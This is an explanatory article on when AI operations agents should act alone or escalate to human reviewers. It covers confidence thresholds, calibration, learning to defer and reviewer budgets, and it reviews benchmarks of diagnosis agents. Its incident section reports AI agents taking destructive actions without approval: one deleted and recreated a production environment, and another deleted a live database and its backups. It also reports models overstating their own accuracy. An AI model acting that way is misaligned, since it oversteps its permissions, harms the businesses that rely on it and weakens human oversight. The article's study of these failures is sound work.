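# Learning to defer and budgeted escalation for AI operations agents

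## The decision to act or to ask a human

An AI operations agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that investigates faults in running software or infrastructure and proposes or carries out fixes. Companies with online services have long had engineers do this work in shifts, on call day and night. An agent can do much of the investigating, but it makes mistakes, and the engineers who could catch them have limited time. For each case, the agent must therefore either act alone or hand the case to a human. Methods for making this choice include selective prediction, learning to defer and budgeted escalation. They come mostly from machine-learning research on simpler tasks, in which a model labels an item or passes it to an expert, and they need some adjustment for operations.

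### One incident from alert to decision

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces a fault through a payment service. A new release keeps objects in memory without limit. Memory fills up, the program stalls while it clears unused data, and payment calls slow down. The checkout system resends requests that aren't answered promptly, and the extra traffic slows the service further. Customers are already abandoning orders by the time response times miss the company's target and an alert fires.

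The alert reports only the slowness, and someone has to trace it back to the faulty release. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, describe what an agent must do in almost the same situation, when a service slows down after a routine deployment. The agent looks up recent changes and the service's owner, then runs a few queries on logs and measurements, chosen to distinguish between the possible causes. It proposes a remedy, such as switching off the new feature or moving traffic elsewhere. Any change to the live system must then pass checks and a limited trial before it reaches everyone.

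Agents can investigate incidents quickly. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. Less than fourteen minutes later, the team's agent had posted a diagnosis to the ticket, with the evidence, the effect on customers, two remaining explanations and a recommended next step. The on-call engineer read the brief, made the judgement it left open and typed a one-sentence instruction. The agent could read the company's cloud accounts but not change them. This account comes from the team that builds the tool, which probably chose a favourable example.

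Suppose the agent at the payment service has found the memory problem and has a fix to propose. Restarting the program empties its memory, and response times recover for a while, but the fault remains. Going back to the previous release removes the cause. Microsoft's *Run Modes*, a documentation page for the company's operations agent, shows a sample message for a similar case. A web application runs slowly because of high memory usage, the agent proposes a restart with 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and the administrator can click Approve or Deny. A restart is the right fix for many faults. At the payment service, it would appear to work until the memory filled up again, and the engineer would have to foresee that from a message of a few lines. Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, writes in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* that language models still struggle to tell causation from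 correlation when they diagnose incidents.

### What a wrong fix costs, and what asking costs

A needless restart wastes a minute of service and some of the engineer's time, but other mistakes do far more damage. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, relays a Financial Times report on a December incident at Amazon's cloud division, where engineers let the Kiro tool make changes to a live system. The tool chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour disruption followed. Employees said no second person had approved the change, although normal practice required it. Amazon calls the incident "user error, not AI error" and says that the engineer had wider permissions than usual and that Kiro requests authorisation before it acts.

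IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports a worse incident from April 2026. Jeremy Crane, the founder of a firm that makes software for car rental businesses, said that an AI agent deleted the firm's live database in nine seconds after trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials without asking first. By his account, the backups were also lost and systems stayed down for more than 30 hours. This was a coding agent rather than an operations agent, but it faced the same choice between acting and asking, and it should have asked.

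Asking a human also has drawbacks, because customers keep leaving the checkout while the agent waits, and the engineer loses sleep or drops other work to answer. Some practitioners therefore want agents to ask much less often. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first and page a human only for faults they cannot resolve. Tane has started a company based on the idea. Hochstein, who writes about software failures, calls AI agents the most complex software systems ever built. Zhao and colleagues make the related point that an agent's actions add another way for the service to fail.

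### The terms

*Escalation* means handing a case to a human for a decision, with or without a proposed fix. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines it slightly more broadly: the decision may also go to a more senior agent or an external workflow. In either case, the agent that asked stops and waits.

The *escalation rate* is the share of cases that go to a human. *Coverage* is the share that the agent handles alone, so the two add up to 100%. An agent that sees 200 cases in a week and hands over 30 has an escalation rate of 15% and a coverage of 85%.

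*Confidence* is a score that should track the probability that the agent's diagnosis or action is right. The score can be wrong, but many policies start from it. The simplest policy uses a *fixed threshold*, a confidence level set by the operator, and sends every case below it to a human, however busy the humans are. Other grounds for escalation don't depend on confidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes irreversible actions and actions above a spending limit, which need a human even when the agent is nearly certain. These cases use up the same *reviewer budget*, which is the number of cases humans can review, or the time they can spend reviewing, in a set period.

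*Review quality* is how often reviewers reject faulty proposals and approve sound ones. It includes both because an engineer who denies every proposal stops all the bad fixes but also blocks the good ones. In the payment incident, a good reviewer approves the return to the old release and doesn't accept a restart as the cure. The reviewer might still allow a restart as a temporary measure, so whether a proposal is sound depends on what it is meant to achieve.

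### Deciding a case and approving a fix

An engineer can decide a case from scratch, by investigating the alert and picking a fix, or can review the agent's answer and accept or reject it. Much of the literature treats these as one job. A single incident can involve both. In *A2H* (2026), a proposed protocol for messages between agents and people, an agent repairing a simulated checkout service first asks an engineer to clear up an ambiguity, which takes the engineer's own knowledge of the system, and later asks for permission to take a critical step.

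Most deferral theory assumes that the human decides from scratch. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), the founding paper of learning to defer, describes a system that outputs the model's prediction unless the model passes, in which case it outputs the human's own prediction. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) explain that the human predicts without seeing the model's prediction because the aim is to reduce the expert's work. They contrast this with AI-assisted decision-making, where the human sees the AI's answer before giving the final one.

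Operations products mostly ask a human for approval. Microsoft recommends its Review mode for production incidents. AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent* describes an agent that starts investigating when an incident comes in and ends by proposing a mitigation plan. AWS's June 2026 *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* grants that agent the permissions for "operator-approved" changes. Developers surveyed in *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) wanted much the same division of labour, with the AI gathering evidence and a human controlling every change to production.

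Vendors' recommendations are weaker evidence than records of use, and they are sometimes inconsistent. For incident response plans, Microsoft's *Run Modes* gives the default as Autonomous, in which the agent acts first and reports afterwards, but *Run modes* on Microsoft's general documentation site gives it as Review. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 research systems and found that 14 only advise, six investigate but cannot change anything, and two act alone within narrow limits. None had been evaluated with a human approving each action, which is the arrangement vendors recommend for production. Even when a system only advises, though, the engineer reads the agent's diagnosis before choosing what to do, and so does not decide unaided.

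Mozannar and colleagues compare learning to defer, in which the human sees only some of the cases and gets no answer from the model, with AI-assisted decision-making, in which the human sees every case together with the AI's answer. An operations agent with an escalation policy combines parts of both, because the on-call engineer sees only some of the cases but gets the agent's answer with each one.

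The theory's guarantees change when the agent asks an engineer to approve a proposed action instead of handing over the case. An engineer can review more proposals in a shift than they could investigate faults, provided they don't redo the agent's work. If the engineer denies the proposal, the payment service stays broken and someone must still investigate, whereas in deferral theory the human's answer closes the case. The proposal may also sway the engineer. An estimate of how often an unaided expert errs on a certain kind of fault doesn't show how often the same expert would approve a plausible restart without checking it.

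*A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) points out that learning to defer also assumes a fixed human who does not learn. But an engineer who approves an agent's fixes night after night forms a view, right or wrong, of when to trust it, and may also tire.

### How many cases, when, and which ones

If an engineer can give proper attention to ten cases in a shift, the obvious remedy for a policy that sends twenty is to send fewer. Microsoft's advice to new customers reduces the number in stages. They should begin with Review, watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, and then switch the types of incident where they always approve to Autonomous. This is already a coarse escalation policy, which a person sets by type of incident without accounting for the agent's confidence in a particular case.

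Reviewers can be overwhelmed when escalations arrive close together, even if the total is manageable. A reviewer who can handle ten cases over eight hours can't handle ten in the twenty minutes after a bad release. Faults tend to arrive in bunches because one fault can set off alerts in the components that depend on it. A policy could respond to the *backlog*, the number of escalated cases waiting for a reviewer, by holding back the less urgent ones or letting the agent handle more alone until the queue shrinks. However, the fault in a held case may be driving customers away, and nobody checks the cases that the agent handles alone.

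Two policies could also send ten cases each, at the same times, but choose different ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) objects to the natural choice, the cases where the agent is least sure, because the human may be just as inaccurate as the model on them. It may be better to hand over cases where the model is surer but the human outperforms it. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of when to show extra information to a person making a decision, with a limit on how often. It points out that a policy that ranks cases badly can use its budget where the information does harm. An escalation policy can also waste its budget, by sending the engineer fixes that were already fine.

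A team that runs an operations agent can set a fixed confidence threshold and accept however many escalations result, or it can match the number of escalations in each period to what its reviewers can handle. The central question is whether the second approach preserves review quality better than the first.

A fair test of two escalation policies must hold their average escalation rates equal. Suppose a threshold sends 30% of cases to humans, a capacity-based rule sends 15%, and reviewers catch a larger share of the bad fixes under the capacity-based rule. That rule may have chosen better times to escalate, or the reviewers may have done better only because they had half as much to read, in which case a threshold set to escalate 15% of cases would have helped them as much. Unequal rates can also favor the policy that escalates more, since the additional human review may keep more faulty fixes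 out of production even if the policy picks its cases poorly. If the average rates are equal, both policies face the same stream of cases, and the same people do the same kind of review, any difference in results probably comes from which cases each policy escalates and when.

The average escalation rates should match, but the hourly rates need not. A capacity-based rule is supposed to escalate less when reviewers are busy and more when they are free, so forcing the rates to match every hour would remove the effect being tested. Giacchetta and colleagues similarly compare a learned policy with the best possible policy under the same budget. Their condition is slightly looser because a policy may use less than its full budget.

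Review quality also covers only the cases that reached a human. Reviewers could look excellent because they saw ten easy proposals while the agent carried out bad fixes elsewhere, so a test must count every faulty fix that reached production, whether a human approved it or the agent acted alone. Comparisons at unequal escalation rates are still useful. A team might halve its escalations and see no more bad fixes than before, though it couldn't yet credit that result to good timing.

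## Selective prediction and fixed confidence thresholds

In selective prediction, a model answers only the cases it is likely enough to get right and leaves the rest to someone else. A fixed confidence threshold is one way to select those cases. Some of the earliest work was on character recognition. Chow (1957) assigned numerical weights to misreading a character, rejecting it and reading it correctly, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. The threshold used today dates back to Chow (1970).

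### Where the number comes from

Suppose a review carries a loss of one unit, which covers the engineer's time and any delay to the fix. A wrong action carries a loss of R units, and a correct action carries none. Suppose also that nothing can go wrong once the agent escalates. If the agent is right with probability p, the average loss is (1 − p) × R from acting and 1 from escalating. Escalating therefore has the lower average loss when (1 − p) × R is greater than 1, so the rule is to escalate when p is below 1 − 1/R.

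If a wrong action costs 20 times as much as a review, the threshold is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, where acting and asking for a review have the same expected cost. An agent that is 97% likely to be right about undoing a release should go ahead, because the expected cost of acting is 0.03 × 20, or 0.6 times the cost of a review. At 90%, the expected cost of acting is twice that of a review, so the agent should ask.

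R varies a great deal between actions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost of rejection that can differ from case to case, and the threshold here can likewise differ between actions. If a needless restart costs as much as five reviews, the threshold for restarts is 0.80. If deleting a live database by mistake costs as much as 1,000 reviews, the threshold for deletions is 0.999. Few teams would trust a confidence score to three decimal places, which is one reason to send irreversible actions to a human whatever the score. Harm can also be a matter of degree, as when a restart relieves a memory fault without curing it. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the rule for any measure of loss: reject when the expected loss is at least the cost of rejecting.

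Reviewers sometimes make mistakes, which the threshold of 1 − 1/R ignores. If a reviewed case still ends in a wrong action with probability e, escalating costs 1 + e × R, and the threshold falls to 1 − 1/R − e. With R at 20 and e at 5%, it falls from 0.95 to 0.90. Learning to defer, covered in a later section, estimates the human's error for each kind of case.

Chow also found how much each additional review is worth. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections equals the error probability at which rejection starts. With R at 20, that probability is 5%. Of 100 cases just below the 0.95 threshold, about five would have gone wrong, so 100 units of review prevent about 100 units of damage and the team breaks even. Cases with lower confidence go wrong more often, so the benefit of each additional review shrinks as the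 threshold rises.

Many teams would struggle to state R, because they would have to express lost orders and an engineer's lost sleep in the same unit. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with two that don't require R. A team can either set a maximum error rate for the cases the model handles alone and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise that error rate. They prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts cases whose expected loss is below a cutoff, rejects those above it and sometimes chooses at random for cases exactly on it.

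A team that starts by limiting the share of cases it escalates also ends up with a threshold, provided it knows the mix of cases and the mix stays the same. If the mix and volume of incidents are steady, a cost-based threshold and a capacity-based one could be the same number, but they diverge when either changes.

### Confidence that is wrong

The rule depends on the true probability that the agent is right, but the agent can only estimate it. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. If an agent is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 diagnoses it gives with 95% confidence are correct.

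*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the 1 − 1/R threshold for AI agents. It proves that adding the same amount to every probability has the same effect as lowering the threshold by that amount, and that the expected cost grows with the size of the bias in either direction. If R is 20, an agent that overstates its chances of being right by five percentage points acts alone on cases that it gets right only 90% of the time, where the expected cost of acting is twice that of asking. An agent that understates its chances by five points escalates every case on which it is less than certain to be right.

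A team that knew about such a bias could cancel it by moving the threshold. But errors in confidence usually differ across kinds of cases, so a single shift is usually not enough. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. An operations team could likewise set separate thresholds for memory faults and network faults, if it had enough past cases of each to estimate them.

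Perfect calibration isn't always necessary, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability lies. If the threshold is 0.8, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. An agent might state 99% on cases it gets right 96% of the time and 90% on cases it gets right 70% of the time. Its numbers are wrong, but a team with records of past outcomes can set the threshold between 90% and 99% and make the right choice for both groups at R = 20. An agent that is right on 80% of cases and states 80% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for deciding which cases to escalate.

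### Risk and coverage

*Selective risk* measures how well a threshold separates good answers from bad ones. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it as the expected loss on accepted cases divided by coverage, the share of cases accepted. If every mistake counts the same, selective risk is the error rate among the cases the agent handles alone. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score ranks cases well, lowers selective risk too. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the *risk–coverage curve*.

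Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the calculation for a finite set of cases: rank them by confidence, find the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average the results. Suppose an agent makes five diagnoses, ranked from most to least confident, and the third and fifth are wrong. The error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, which average about 0.20. If both mistakes had ranked last, the area would have been 0.13, the best possible with two errors in five. An uninformative confidence score would give about 0.40, because the expected error rate would be two in five at every level of coverage.

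The area can mislead a team that is choosing an agent. Franc and colleagues explain that it is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels with equal weight. An operations team with few reviewers might run only at coverage above 85%, where two agents with the same area could perform quite differently.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

A team can also start from a target error rate and choose the threshold to meet it. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, does this and then checks on separate data that the error rate stays at or below the target. The separate data is needed because the threshold that looks best on one set of cases partly reflects luck.

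Guarantees of this kind typically hold with high probability for new cases from the same population as the test cases. They apply to the average error rate over accepted cases, so the rate for one type of fault can be much higher than the target. Suppose the cases an agent accepts are all either full disks, where it is right 98% of the time, or faults after new releases, where it is right 85% of the time. If 90% of accepted cases are full disks, the overall error rate is 3.3%, below a target of 5%. In a week when only half are full disks, the rate is 8.5%, although neither the agent nor the threshold has changed.

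If the agent's confidence were accurate for every type of fault, each case it accepted at a threshold of 0.95 would have at most a 5% chance of error, whatever the mix of faults. But a change in the mix could still alter how many cases fell below the threshold and went to the engineers, and the threshold does not limit that number.

### The thresholds that language models use when left to decide

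In the methods described so far, a separate program could compare the agent's score with the threshold. Many agents instead decide for themselves whether to ask, so the effective threshold is a property of the language model. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this threshold in eight models. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would prefer. A fifth task, on ethical dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a secondary check.

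Each model made a prediction, saw it again and then chose whether to implement it or escalate. In most runs the prompt also gave a hint about accuracy, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. The researchers varied the hint to find the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column below applies the 1 − 1/R rule in reverse to show how many times worse than a review an error would have to be for that threshold to be right.

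| Model | Implicit threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% or 56% (the paper gives both) | 2.2 or 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

The thresholds for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 38 points, even though the models come from the same family. Model size didn't predict the threshold either. The figures are rough because they come from a straight line fitted to curves that, for several models, went up and down. A threshold over 100% only means that the line was still above 50% at perfect accuracy. The prompts in these runs also didn't specify costs, so there was no correct threshold. Still, a team that swapped one model for another could see its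 escalation rate change sharply even if it kept the same policy.

The researchers then left out the hint and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. Models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions ranged from 38 points too low on loans to 27 points too high on toxic comments. Applying the same threshold correction across all conditions would make some of those errors worse.

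Stating the costs of errors and reviews in the prompt helped some models. When an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should act only if it is more than 75% confident. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between acting and escalating in 62.0% of cases at first, 63.9% when the prompt stated the costs, 61.9% when the model reasoned at length, and 78.8% with both. Stating the costs raised GPT-5-mini's figure from 64.7% to 75.8%, and adding longer reasoning raised it to 87.1%.

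Further training improved the results again. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the hint, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with 1. The model then chose correctly in every case but one, including on the film task, which it had not seen in training. When the hint was missing, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and applied the same arithmetic. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when the cost ratio was 4. So the training taught the model to apply the rule to an accuracy it had been given, but an operations agent facing a new fault usually has no such number. The tasks were also simple yes-or-no predictions scored against the recorded human decision, so the human was right by definition.

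### Testing a threshold before deployment

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for deciding whether an agent and its escalation policy are fit for use. The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested it on clinical auditing, where an agent reads a patient's record, answers a question about it and states its confidence. One such question is whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. They ran 16 systems on the same 750 cases.

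They used half the cases to choose each system's threshold, picking the one that needed the least human review while beating the reliability target by five points. They then froze the threshold and applied it to the other half. A policy qualified only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target. A team whose policy fails can't adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies qualified with the five-point margin, compared with 46% without it.

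The combined reliability of the agent and its reviewers is the share of cases the agent handles alone times its accuracy on them, plus the share reviewed times the reviewers' success rate. Claude Sonnet 5 handled 70.4% of cases alone and got about 84% of those right. With the remaining 29.6% going to reviewers who succeed 90% of the time, the combined reliability is 85.6%. With no review, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 had nearly the same accuracy (72.8% and 72.5%), but at the same target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases. Its confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

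Coarse scores also caused problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence values, and no threshold could send more than about a third of cases to a human without sending all of them. It qualified at 76% only by sending every case. The lottery in Franc and colleagues' rule would allow review rates in between, but it would send some cases to a human and not others with the same score.

The reviewers' 90% success rate is an assumption, since nobody reviewed the escalated cases. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered it to 80%, the average share needing review rose from 53.0% to 76.3%, and 311 of the 496 policies sent everything to humans. They also report the lowest reviewer success rate at which each policy would still qualify. It was 66.1% for GPT-5.5's policy and 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna's, only one percentage point below the assumed rate.

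The bigger problem for choosing between fixed and capacity-based escalation is that each calculation uses the same success rate whether reviewers see a tenth of the cases or two thirds. The paper acknowledges that the rate may vary with the policy, because a stricter threshold can send reviewers harder cases. But its experiment can't detect harm from overload, so it can't show that a lighter load improves review.

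### "Indeterminate" is an answer

In the clinical audit, an agent can answer yes or no, or return one of two indeterminate verdicts, for missing data or for medical ambiguity. About a fifth of the cases were indeterminate, and that verdict was the correct answer for them. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish an indeterminate verdict, which is a finding about the patient's record, from escalation, which is a decision about who checks the finding. An agent can be highly confident that the record lacks the necessary data, in which case its verdict may need no review, and it can also be unsure of a "yes".

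A policy of sending every indeterminate verdict to a human reviewed 48.9% of cases on average, against 53.0% for the policy based on confidence alone, although the authors had expected it to waste reviewers' time. Indeterminate verdicts were right only 49.3% of the time, compared with 75.7% for definite ones, so the type of verdict helped predict errors. The authors still prefer to escalate on confidence, because this pattern might not hold elsewhere and the alternative policy would not detect a change, but they concede that using both signals would work better than using either alone.

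The distinction is harder to maintain in operations. An audit can close with the finding that the record doesn't settle the question. But if an operations agent correctly concludes that the logs can't show which of two changes broke the checkout, the checkout is still broken. Even if nobody needs to check that conclusion, an engineer still has to decide what to try. A team that measures only whether diagnoses are correct would miss this part of the reviewers' work.

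### Ten cases or 120

A fixed threshold keeps the standard for escalation constant but doesn't limit how many cases the agent escalates. Suppose 100 incidents arrive on an ordinary day and the agent's confidence is below the threshold on 10% of them, so engineers get 10 cases. If 400 incidents arrive on a bad day and the agent's confidence is below the threshold on 30% of them, engineers get 120 cases, 12 times as many.

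The two increases are likely to happen together, because a fault that sets off a burst of alerts is often new, and the agent then has less information to work with. Better calibration wouldn't prevent the surge in escalations. A perfectly calibrated agent that met 120 unfamiliar faults would report low confidence on all of them and escalate them, as the rule requires.

The problem comes from the derivation, which assigns every review a cost of one unit. That is reasonable while engineers have time to spare, but on the bad day a review may delay a more urgent one. If the true cost of a review rises fivefold and the cost of a wrong action stays the same, R falls from 20 to 4 and the right threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.75. Chow's rule therefore produces fewer escalations when reviewers are busy, provided someone updates the cost. A fixed threshold still reflects the cost from the quiet day.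 A later section covers thresholds based on a reviewer budget.

### Reasons to keep the threshold fixed

The simplicity of a fixed threshold matters a lot during an incident, because an on-call engineer only has to remember one number to predict what the agent will do. Managers can also challenge the threshold if they disagree with the costs it implies. A threshold of 0.95 implies that a bad fix costs as much as 20 reviews, so a manager who thinks the true figure is 50 can ask for 0.98.

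A fixed threshold is also easy to audit. If the agent made a bad change at a confidence of 0.93 and the threshold was 0.95, an investigator can tell from the log that the threshold wasn't enforced. If the threshold changes with the workload, the investigator also needs a record of the queue at that moment and of the formula used to set the threshold. A fixed threshold is simpler to test, too. Chatrath and colleagues could run each system once and then try every threshold on the saved results. To test a policy that responds to workload, they would also have needed realistic arrival times and some account of how reviewers behave under pressure.

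A fixed threshold also treats identical proposals with the same confidence consistently, whether they arrive on a quiet afternoon or during an outage. If the threshold drops when engineers are busy, a customer whose service fails at a busy time gets less protection from human review than one whose service failed the day before, even though the risk may be no smaller. A company that has promised human approval for certain changes may have no right to relax that requirement because the queue is long.

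Two cases sent to a human may get different amounts of scrutiny. With 120 proposals waiting, an engineer may spend ten minutes on the first and approve the last after a glance.

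## How well operations agents know when they are wrong

A threshold picks out the risky cases only if the agent's score ranks them below the safe ones. For incident diagnosis, the agent could state its own confidence, or it could diagnose the same incident several times so that a program can check whether the answers agree. A program can also score how complete the evidence is, or how closely the incident resembles past ones. A separate model can learn from past outcomes to predict when the agent is wrong. Recent studies of diagnosis agents mostly measure how often the agents are right, which doesn't show whether any of these scores works.

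### How often agents find the cause

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 incidents from eight public datasets. Each agent gets data from before and during a fault and lists the components most likely to have caused it. Accuracy is the share of incidents in which its first choice is correct.

The best run was correct on 80 of 90 cases (88.9%). It used OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol model in Codex, a coding agent that writes its own programs to search the data. Each case took about four and a half minutes and cost about 26 cents. On three cheaper models, Codex and two other simple set-ups averaged 65% to 77%, while five published agents with hand-built procedures averaged 16% to 53%. With the cheaper models, Codex found 81% of the faults in services but only 64% of those in nodes, the machines that services run on.

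The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can identify what went wrong inside the component or how to repair it. An agent that correctly identified the payment service as faulty could still propose a useless restart.

Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, found much lower accuracy in six open models that a company could run on its own machines. The agents had to name both the faulty component and the type of fault. The best model had the right pair among its top three answers in 36% of cases on one system and 9% on another. These models are weaker than the ones Bi and colleagues used, and the task is harder, so the results aren't directly comparable.

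### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose a team uses the 88.9% agent, which misdiagnosed ten of the 90 cases, and its engineers can review ten cases. At that accuracy, the number of errors they see depends on how well the agent's score ranks the cases. If the score ranks the ten wrong diagnoses lowest, the engineers see all of them. If it is uninformative, they can expect to see about one, and the agent acts on the other nine.

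Ten errors are also too few to test a score properly. If a score flagged eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for the share it would catch in the long run would be about 44% to 97%. The more accurate the agent, the more cases a test needs to collect the same number of errors.

Some wrong answers look much like correct ones. Bi and colleagues describe a fault in an online shop where the inventory service stopped accepting connections. The inventory service raised no errors and received fewer and fewer requests, while the cart service, which depended on it, produced many errors. Flow-of-Action, an agent that follows written procedures, picked a generic procedure and blamed the cart service, and its built-in judge accepted the answer in the first round. The cart's logs contained 609 lines reporting that the inventory service had refused a connection, but the procedure had no step for reading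 logs. A check that the agent had completed its procedure would therefore have found nothing wrong.

An agent could also decline to answer, but the benchmark scores a missing answer as zero, the same as a wrong one. Running on GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper OpenAI model, the published agent mABC still declared the cause undetermined in 42 of 89 cases, mostly where the data included few or no records of calls between services. It was right in ten of the 47 cases it did answer, or 21%. Running on Claude Haiku 5.5, it answered 85 cases and was also right in 21% of them. The comparison is between two different models, but it gives no sign that mABC declined the cases it was more likely to get wrong.

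### Stated confidence and repeated runs

Asking the agent to state its confidence as a number takes almost no extra work. *PACE-LM* (2023), an early attempt to improve on that number for cloud incidents, had GPT-4 rate the strength of the evidence from past incidents and then the proposed root cause, and combined the two ratings into one calibrated score. GPT-4 is several generations old, and today's agents also gather their own evidence, so we can infer little about current systems from those results.

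Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, had a prototype of their diagnosis agent state its confidence, but dropped the feature. The numbers were poorly calibrated and changed when the agent ran again on the same incident. The paper gives no figures for this, but the finding fits the errors that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured on simpler prediction tasks.

Agreement between runs could serve as a confidence score. For example, a team could run the agent three times and escalate whenever the diagnoses differ. Bi and colleagues ran some of their agents three times to measure stability. They didn't test this use of agreement, but their results show roughly how well it could work.

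With GPT-6 Luna, the two agents that investigate step by step solved about half the cases in all three runs, about a third in only some runs and about 15% in none. Escalating whenever the three answers disagreed would catch the cases solved in only some runs. It would catch the cases never solved only if the wrong answers differed between runs, which the paper doesn't report. If the wrong answers in those cases were always the same, the agents would be right on about 77% of the cases where all three answers agreed, compared with about 69% for a single run. If they always differed, the agents would be right on every case where all three answers agreed.

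The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol is more consistent, so disagreement between runs flags fewer of its errors. At its medium reasoning setting, Codex gave 35 wrong answers in 270 attempts, three for each of 90 cases. At most seven cases were right in some runs and wrong in others, so at least 21 of the wrong answers came from cases that Codex got wrong every time. Comparing the runs might still expose some of these errors if the wrong answers differed, but a team would have to pay for three investigations of every incident.

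### ARGUS and the completeness of evidence

ARGUS diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, but can't change anything itself. When an alert fires, the agent looks for matching runbooks (written procedures for known problems), similar past incidents and background notes. It then queries the live system and posts a diagnosis, recommended fixes and a confidence label in the engineers' chat channel.

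A fixed rule computes the label from a record of the investigation. The rule uses the share of the agent's queries that succeeded and the number of background sources, from zero to three, that produced a match. If every query succeeded, the label is Very High when at least two sources matched and High otherwise. If at least 60% of queries succeeded, but not all, the label is High when at least one source matched and Medium when none did. Lower success rates give Medium or Low, and an investigation with no successful query gets Low or Very Low. The same record always produces the same label, and an engineer can check the calculation.

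Senja and colleagues injected ten faults into a test system and ran the agent once on each. Raters then judged whether the diagnosis named the exact fault, whether evidence supported every claim and whether an engineer could carry out the fix as written. The table shows how many outputs fully met each standard, based on the published rule and results.

| Label | Cases | Diagnosis | Evidence | Fix |
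|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | 7 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| High | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

All three outputs with a defective fix would be labelled Very High. If a team had let a similar agent act alone only at that level, the agent would have carried out the three defective fixes, and engineers would have reviewed three sound ones. Ten cases are too few to show that higher labels go with worse fixes, since random labels would put all three defective fixes in the larger Very High group 29% of the time. But the results give no reason to think that a higher label means a better fix.

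The label has not been tested on a completely wrong diagnosis either. According to the paper, ARGUS found the correct root cause in all ten cases, although two diagnoses missed part of the mechanism.

The rule counts queries that succeed, whether or not they are useful. In one case, all 20 queries succeeded, but the agent told engineers to check the connection to a password store that appeared nowhere in the evidence. In another, the agent correctly found that a program's image, the packaged copy that Kubernetes runs, had a non-existent version tag, but then suggested a command for the wrong image registry. Even a perfectly accurate label for the diagnosis would not have revealed that error.

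The label also doesn't fall when the agent lacks access to a whole system, because the agent makes no query there that could fail. One engineer recalled a real incident in which ARGUS reported that an image was unavailable. An automatic clean-up rule in the company's Amazon account had deleted it, but ARGUS couldn't see that account, and nothing in its message showed this.

Similarity to past incidents added little here. All three background sources matched in nine of the ten cases, so the number of matches barely distinguished the cases. A match isn't necessarily relevant, because Kubernetes alerts use similar wording for unrelated faults. Three of the test faults set off the same alert for different reasons. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that the old cause applies, though a low one may still be a useful sign that an incident is new.

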